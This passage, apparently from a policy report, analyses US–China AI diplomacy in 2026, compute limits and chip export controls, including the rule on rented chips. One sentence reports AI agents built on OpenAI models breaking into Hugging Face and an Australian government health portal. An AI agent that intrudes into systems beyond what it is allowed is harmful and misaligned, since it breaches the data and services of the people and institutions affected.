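On the middle estimates of algorithmic progress, a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would stop a hidden site with 10,000 H100s from training today's most restricted models for only about two years. Governments could lower the limit, but smaller sites could then break it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a site would need about 8,000 H100s to break the ban within a year, down from about 80,000. A site with 8,000 would draw about 8 megawatts, which is already below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. Another tenfold cut would reduce the number of H100s needed to 800.

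MIRI's draft proposes restricting research, which could slow this decline. Plan A also heavily limits algorithmic progress while letting the monitored data centres expand, because a hidden project can copy new algorithms much more easily than it can obtain new chips. The monitored projects would then keep their lead for longer, but only if governments could stop researchers from discovering or sharing better methods.

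Alexander expects verification between rivals to become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, since anyone could then hide enough of them. He thinks governments have at most a few decades before that happens and should use an agreement to solve the safety problems within about ten years. Even this schedule is uncertain, because estimates of how fast compute needs are falling vary widely. If they fell tenfold each year, a model that 80,000 H100s could train in a year today would need only 80 after three years. If they fell threefold each year, it would still need about 3,000, which is too few for satellites to find reliably but enough that investigators might trace the chips.

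## What have governments agreed so far, and what have they refused?

Inspections and searches could not begin until governments agreed to them. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. American officials also claimed a plan for "joint guardrails" and an understanding that humans must be involved in major military decisions, but they did not produce a text for either. None of these outcomes limits compute, allows inspections or slows AI development.

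### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the agreement an important first step.

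Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement of the pledge and reports that China's official summary echoed it. Both governments gave up little, since neither had announced a plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The pledge also has no effect on data centres, because a government could keep it while training models of any size. Inspectors could not check compliance by counting chips, since an AI system that advises on a launch might need only a few chips at a military base.

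Biden left office two months later. When President Trump and Xi first met in Trump's second term, in South Korea in October 2025, Xi suggested that the two countries could work together on several issues, including AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found the American response unclear. It also noted that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. Each side's account of the later meetings is therefore worth comparing with the other's.

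Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, first during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The main political result, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, was a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On AI, the visit led mostly to plans for more talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of this summit and the next.

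Specialists disagreed about how much this was worth. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of experts on relations in science and technology, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain. Fudan University (2026), which has an AI governance centre in Shanghai, credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

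### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg described them as the countries' first AI dialogue in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), although officials had already met in Geneva.

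The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Recent events had given both governments a reason to want one. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

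After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, as reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
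| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

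The two texts match closely, but the American deadline would allow a meeting in October and the Chinese one would not. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese-language version of the list, also gives November. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, so they appear to count the September talks as the first.

The most visible difference is what each side calls the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use his term, but China kept "AI" in its own text. Mint, an Indian newspaper, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording", which is not a promise to adopt it.

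Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including today's chatbots, while MIRI's draft treaty uses the word only for AI well beyond human ability. If the two governments promised to prevent "dangerous super intelligence" without defining it, one could take the promise to cover a technology that does not exist yet, and the other could take it to cover products already on sale.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but Xinhua's summary does not link it to AI.

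CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts still thought the steps were important because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, Washington had further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

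In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. But reports of the meeting from NPR, Reuters and Bloomberg do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place.

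The day after the meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

These are different rules. The first would require a person to take part whenever AI makes a military decision, perhaps including when a drone selects a target or an air-defence system fires at a missile. The second could let AI do both without a person, as long as a person had ordered the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. Neither government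 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Beijing's account doesn't confirm Bessent's claim. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua's summary, reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) gives the same account. Xi's words are compatible with a rule on military decisions but do not mention one, and they describe what the countries should do rather than what they had agreed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

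If Bessent is right, the understanding goes well beyond the one reached in Lima in 2024, because it covers far more than nuclear weapons. But it is less well documented than the Lima pledge, which both governments recorded in their own summaries. China could later deny agreeing to the broader rule, or interpret it differently, and Washington would have no shared text to cite.

Trump announced the other result himself on 20 November, telling reporters, "So, President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which carries NPR's report, found no details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted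 regulations.

The Chinese summary contains a more general promise. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. This could be the basis for the guardrails, but Beijing has not called the plan that.

### What Washington wants

In September, Trump opposed new controls. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to the "hoax" of global warming.

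He also explained why he opposed closer cooperation: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). This is an objection to sharing technology, but it also applies to inspections, because an inspector might learn how the leading country stays ahead.

Eight weeks later Trump was promising guardrails because, he said, the technology "may be too super". KJZZ connects the announcement with growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. The change is some evidence that political will can shift quickly once leaders are frightened. But a promise to negotiate guardrails is easy for a president to make, and Trump had not said what they would require of American developers.

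His other remarks that day suggest the opposite. He said he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States, despite opposition from voters in both parties, and would not let American companies build them abroad. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins SI wins." A president who believes this has a strong reason to reject any limit that would make him lose the lead.

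If Trump did stop American companies from building data centres abroad, an agreement might become simpler, because more of the world's compute would be under the direct authority of one of the two governments and fewer host countries would have to consent. But the Gulf states and others that had counted on American ones would have more reason to look for Chinese partners.

Bessent has given the most developed account of how cooperation and competition could coexist. In his November speech, he said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. After Shenzhen, he argued that keeping American developers in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

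On this view, governments can cooperate on warnings, testing and human command while competing to have the best models. A compute limit would not fit this arrangement because it would restrict the competition itself. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by Global Times, similarly thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

### What Beijing wants

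In public, Xi has been more open than Trump to limits on AI. At the White House on 24 September, he said that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* contrasts this with Trump's post of the same day. But Xi did not propose a limit on training or offer to open any data centre to inspectors. Human control can mean anything from requiring a person to approve a missile launch to banning models that people might be unable to switch off.

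China has been more specific about what it wants the United States to stop doing. In Lima, Xi criticised the "small yard, high fences" approach, a reference to American export controls. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new chip restrictions of November 2026. China therefore wants both safety talks and better access to chips. An agreement that offered chips in return for limits could serve both aims, but the two aims could also conflict, because more chips would help China catch up.

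In the White House remarks quoted by The Business Times, Xi neither asked for a slowdown nor ruled one out. Trump's claim about "China's position" therefore does not show that Beijing has rejected one.

At the Shenzhen meetings, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration on the need to avoid nuclear war and agreed to discuss nuclear risks. Global Times published the argument that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the other two. Beijing could make the same objection to a freeze on AI chips, because China has far less compute than the United States.

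### What the agreements leave out

The United States and China have not agreed even to report their large data centres to each other. They would use their incident channel to report problems that had already occurred, whereas a register of data centres would show each side's capabilities before any incident.

At 40% of peak speed, the American data centre Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 days, reaching the highest of the proposed limits on training. None of the announced agreements would forbid such a run, require the United States to tell China about it, or let a Chinese official visit the site. The United States likewise has no oversight of Huawei's site at Horinger.

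In September, DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that no deal to slow AI development was in sight. It cited analysts who expected competition over AI, chips and rare earths to limit US and Chinese leaders to symbolic agreements. Two months later, the promise of guardrails had made public statements warmer, but it included no commitment to slow down.

Trump has refused to put on "brakes" or to "integrate" American and Chinese work, and he opposes international regulation in general. But in the public accounts of these summits, neither government proposed a compute threshold or an inspection to the other, so we can't conclude that they considered joint limits on data centres and rejected them. The lack of proposals is strong evidence that such limits were not close to being agreed in 2026, but weaker evidence of how the governments would answer a detailed offer, especially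 after a serious accident.

### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

Governments have also tried to include more countries through the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, and governments discuss it at the dialogue. Neither can order a country to close a data centre or admit inspectors.

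China had presented its own plan a month earlier, at a conference in Shanghai. *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone* (Cairns, 2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus and that China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Li complained that a few countries and companies held the key resources, and warned that AI could become "an exclusive game". Days before the conference, the Trump administration had published a plan to remove red tape and establish American dominance in AI.

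Li was asking for wider access to AI, which is almost the opposite of a cap on it. His message would appeal to the many countries that have no AI data centres. An organisation set up to spread AI could still host negotiations about limits, just as the IAEA both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. China has not said that its organisation would carry out inspections.

The United States rejects centralised global governance of AI. American officials said so at the UN in September 2025, and in November 2026 VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In the same remarks he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it".

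UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless used his final address to the General Assembly, in September 2026, to urge leaders to adopt guardrails on AI. That week the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council. The Council could impose binding restrictions on data centres, but either the United States or China could veto them.

Trump's objection to global regulation does not necessarily extend to a deal with China alone. He described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", and MIRI's draft treaty would also start with the US and China. A two-country deal suits a president who distrusts international bodies, but it could strengthen other countries' impression of a cartel. The UN bodies cannot produce the agreement themselves, but they could later reduce that concern by giving other countries a voice.

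### Is this the limit, or a start?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the United States and China can achieve given their current relationship. VOA reports that he sees the United States as ahead but China as close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore still hopes to win, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks the talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

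Other specialists focused more on what might follow. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic first goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rose, depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

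These views differ partly because McGuire was discussing what the two governments could accept in the autumn of 2026, while Sisson was discussing what they might build later. Neither predicted inspections of data centres. They also disagree about whether small agreements can improve the relationship enough to make larger ones possible, or whether competition will keep agreements small.

The present arrangement may not last long enough to settle the matter. Officials negotiated the AI talks alongside a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so a new trade war could interrupt both. The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has only about two years left in office. Momentum can also be lost easily, as it was after Biden and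 Xi made their statement in Lima. The next Trump–Xi meeting came almost a year later and produced only a suggestion that the countries might work together on AI.

George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thinks the two governments may prefer to make progress on farm trade first, because it is simpler than AI or chip controls and could build trust. That order would be sensible if AI were developing slowly, but otherwise the governments could use up the time they have for an AI agreement negotiating over farm trade.

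Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments published a text on guardrails, particularly one that required either of them to disclose or restrict something, it would suggest that McGuire had underestimated what they could agree on. Another promise to keep talking would be consistent with his assessment.

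## Do chip export controls help or hinder a joint agreement?

The United States already uses export controls, aimed mainly at China, to limit who may own or rent large numbers of AI chips. The controls work because a few companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries, make the world's most advanced AI chips. A joint agreement would depend on the same companies. But Washington uses its controls to stay ahead of China, so Beijing would have to agree to much the same tools that Washington now uses against it.

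### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia designs its processors with specialised software, most of it American. TSMC then prints the designs onto silicon with ASML's machines. Only ASML sells the most advanced of these, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in one package. A shortage of either part or of packaging capacity delays the finished chip.

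In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory as well as AI processors. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the rule covers memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold chosen to include every stack then in production. Huawei therefore relies on stockpiled and smuggled memory.

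American rules can bind foreign manufacturers because Washington claims authority over many goods they make with American technology. American companies account for nearly half of world sales of chips and chip-making equipment, and a larger share of essential design tools, according to the industry association SIA (2024). Penalties make Washington's claim credible. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without a licence, according to *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office.

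China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade could cut off most of the world's new AI chips, including those for American companies, which gives Washington another reason to defend the island and to want TSMC factories on American soil. Export controls may weaken one restraint on Beijing, since China would lose less from a halt in production if it could not buy the best chips anyway. China's claim is far older than AI, so how much this would affect a decision about war is guesswork.

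A joint agreement would need monitors in TSMC's factories, and Beijing would object to any text that treated Taiwan as a state. MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, which would avoid that problem in the text. But the monitors would still be working in disputed territory, and an AI agreement could not settle that dispute.

### What China may buy

The first broad controls, introduced in October 2022, required licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and equipment to make such chips in China. Converge Digest's *Summary of new U.S. multilateral controls on advanced semiconductors* (2022) quotes a Commerce official as saying that China was using supercomputing to track its own citizens and modernise its military.

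Washington relaxed part of this policy in January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where they used to presume a refusal. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best. To qualify, a seller must meet several conditions:

- The sale may not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them.
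- China and Macau together may receive at most half as many chips of a given model as customers in the United States have.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment on American soil.

The US government also collects 25% on these sales. It still normally refuses a licence when a Chinese company wants to buy advanced chips for a site outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that such purchases need a licence, after exporters asked whether the rule still applied.

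### The November rule on rented chips

None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that they could use chips they were not allowed to import or own if the chips were in a foreign data centre. BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure, TPP for short, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles:

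TPP of an H100 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, the level at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training. So a Chinese company that rents chips abroad without a licence is now held to a limit close to one of those proposed for a treaty, while American companies have no such limit.

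National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the fullest account of the other provisions. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the US government thinks buyers there might pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that pick videos or products for users, can qualify for an exemption.

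| How a Chinese company might get American AI chips | American policy in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Import Nvidia's newest chips | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Import the H200 or similar chips | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Buy advanced chips for its own site abroad | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Rent more than about 760 H100s abroad | Supplier or data centre needs a licence, decided case by case |
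| Rent fewer | No licence needed under the November rule |

Beijing reacted within a day. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern dealings between China and other countries.

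The rule also came from officials who were preparing to talk to China about AI safety. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Bessent pushed it through. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned days earlier. Huang had been the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls. If Doshi is right, the timing is weak evidence of Washington's negotiating strategy, but Beijing still had to respond to the rule just before a summit.

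### How many chips get through?

By ChinaTalk's central estimates, Chinese developers get more than twice as much computing power from chips rented abroad as from smuggled ones. Both figures are uncertain, and researchers have to infer the scale of smuggling from indirect evidence.

One way to estimate remote use is to look at data centres' capacity and customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, three gigawatts could run three million of them, about three times ChinaTalk's later estimate for all rented chips. Capacity gives only an upper limit because many of those sites serve American companies or do ordinary computing.

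The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) quotes an industry source who thought that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese companies abroad in the year before the May guidance. This is one person's estimate, and some of those chips may also appear in the totals for rented computing power.

Smuggled chips would also complicate a joint agreement, because they are the most likely to be missing from a register. A Chinese owner has no reason to declare chips bought in breach of American law if doing so could lead to penalties. Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty, which would reward the smugglers' customers but might bring several hundred thousand chips under inspection.

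### Tools that a joint agreement could reuse

Supporters of export controls can point out that the controls are building much of what a joint agreement would need. The monthly reports for the five countries must name the buyer and its ultimate parent company, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A treaty's chip register would need nearly the same entries. Pressure from BIS also seems to be leading other governments to keep their own records. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

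The November rule also deals with two ways of evading a compute limit. It counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, so a company cannot escape the limit by dividing a job among them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers intermediaries, such as a non-Chinese company that trains or supplies models for a Chinese one. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier must assume that the restrictions apply.

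Factories have similar duties. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required chip manufacturers and packaging companies to check who had designed the chips they made. The November rule tightens this check and in many cases requires the designer to be approved. In a joint agreement, the same check would make it harder for a government to order AI chips through a front company.

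The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, to help enforce export controls. If manufacturers added this feature to comply with American law, treaty inspectors might later use it to look for chips that had left declared sites.

But these tools would need substantial changes to support a joint agreement. The reports go only to the US government, and the laboratories that test H200s must be American. More seriously, the controls leave out most of what China would want to count, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and export controls do not limit how many chips they install at home. A register that covers Malaysia but omits Texas would be of little use to China. Extending it to American sites would be technically easy, but it would require a new law and a willingness to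 share the results with a rival.

### China's restrictions on American chips

The argument against controls is that they lead Beijing to see foreign chips as a weapon, and so to build its own supply. In the January rule, Washington says openly that its policy aims to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". After reading this, Beijing is unlikely to believe that the next set of chip rules is meant for everyone's safety.

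China's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip fits that argument. Chinese authorities at first allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026), and Nvidia restarted production in March. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. But the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, and Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Deliveries were still negligible in July.

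Beijing then let in a limited number of H200s. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August it was approving imports case by case and making companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but did not say why.

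By then about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters figure in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That would equal about a fifth of the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers can use. The Reuters figure may be too high, because at $30,000 a chip the stock would be worth $18 billion, over seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. But even a fraction of that stock would show that Beijing was willing to make its developers wait for computing power they had wanted to buy.

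It is less clear that American controls caused this. The Chinese state began investing heavily in chips in 2014, eight years before the controls of October 2022, so the ambition to be independent came first. But the controls brought Chinese chipmakers customers, because companies such as ByteDance had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia. Beijing may also have held back the H200s to protect Huawei's sales or to bargain for newer chips.

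China's effort to make its own AI chips has not so far given it an independent supply, since Huawei's output this year will probably equal less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. For now, the controls have kept the world's AI chips dependent on a few factories, which helps any future agreement. If China builds a full supply chain, monitors would have to work in Chinese factories as well, and cutting off foreign supplies would no longer be much of a penalty. However, China might find it easier to accept monitoring of chips it had designed itself.

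### The backdoor dispute

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. A backdoor is a hidden way to spy on a device or switch it off. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and Beijing published no evidence of any. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia halted its production that August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*.

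The H200 raised the same suspicion because it has to pass through the United States so that Washington can collect its 25% and a laboratory can test it. Engadget reports that Chinese officials worried that chips routed this way might contain hidden vulnerabilities. A procedure meant to reassure Americans about the chips they were selling therefore made China more suspicious of them.

China's concern may be partly an excuse to favour its own manufacturers, but it would be reasonable even if China had no chip industry. A chip that can prove where it is, or that stops working without a valid licence, gives some power to whoever holds the keys. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to use such features to enforce a limit on training, and Beijing has already objected to a milder version.

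This favours checks that sit outside the chip, such as power meters and network taps, which both sides can build and take apart. It is also a reason for supporters of a joint agreement to be careful about the Chip Security Act. The law would put useful equipment into many chips, but if Washington introduced that equipment alone and for its own purposes, Beijing might refuse to trust it later under a treaty.

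### Could Washington trade chips for limits?

Under both Belfield's chip agreement and MIRI's draft treaty, China would accept outside checks in return for hardware that the United States now withholds. MIRI's draft would also require China to accept strict limits.

Washington bargains with its export controls, but neither of the two bargains below put any limit on AI. In July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence, while the Emirates reaffirmed a commitment to invest in American data centres. It has also made concessions to China. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, but two months later, after trade talks with Beijing, it suspended the measure for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

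Such a trade requires something China wants. China's treatment of the H200 suggests that it doesn't value last-generation chips much, and its anger at the November rule suggests that it values rented access to newer ones more. Rented access would also be easier to trade, because Washington could withdraw it if China broke its promises but could not recall chips already in China.

A first exchange could be small. BIS decides applications under the November rule case by case, so it could license a Chinese developer to rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia on condition that inspectors could check how it used them. The condition would matter because those chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. The site would be on neutral ground and contain no Chinese military secrets. But China would be relying on computing power that Washington could cut off at any time, and it would reasonably ask to see an American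 site in return.

Opponents of easing controls answer that more chips would help China catch up, whatever it promised about their use. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat in the Senate, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. Bessent's case for keeping American developers in the lead also supports keeping the controls. Washington might also gain by waiting, if Huawei falls further behind as Epoch AI expects.

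The first of these objections is strongest against selling chips outright and much weaker against renting them out under inspection. The argument for waiting is better, but only for someone who thinks that the danger from AI won't arrive in the meantime. It also assumes that the controls will work, even though Chinese developers got more than half of their estimated compute by renting and smuggling.

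There is also a case for treating chips as an export to promote and selling them without asking for limits in return. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. But once Washington has given access to the H200 in return for a share of the revenue, it cannot offer the same access in exchange for inspections.

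Congress could limit what a president can offer in a bargain by writing firm restrictions into law, because the president would then need its consent to trade them away. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which aims to stop foreign adversaries from using American technology through the cloud. For now, the administration can change the November rule by itself. Companies and governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, nine days after the US–China trade truce expires, so the administration may be tempted to soften it in exchange for concessions on tariffs or minerals before anyone has asked for limits on AI.

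## Why might rivals fail to agree even if they fear the same danger?

Washington and Beijing could settle on a fair exchange of chips for limits and still not sign it, because each would have to trust the other to comply. In 2025 an interviewer asked the American Vice President, JD Vance, whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know. If Americans paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats his answer as a case of the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both gain from an agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

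Vance did not say what he would do if he knew that China would pause. He might pause too, or he might take the chance to win. Better information about China would solve the problem only if he would rather pause than try to win.

### Hold back or race

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers below show how much a government values each outcome. They are illustrative, not estimates.

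| This government's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4 to a government, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a government would still race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

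If racing alone pays only 2, each government does best by copying the other. This is an assurance game. When a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its choices are worth:

holding back: 3p

racing: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

If a government does better by racing unless its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back, two governments that would both prefer a joint pause will still race when each thinks the other is only 40% likely to hold back.

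The game the leaders are in depends on what they think they would gain by winning. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" implies that the payoff for racing alone is much higher than 3.

### How much cheating inspectors have to catch

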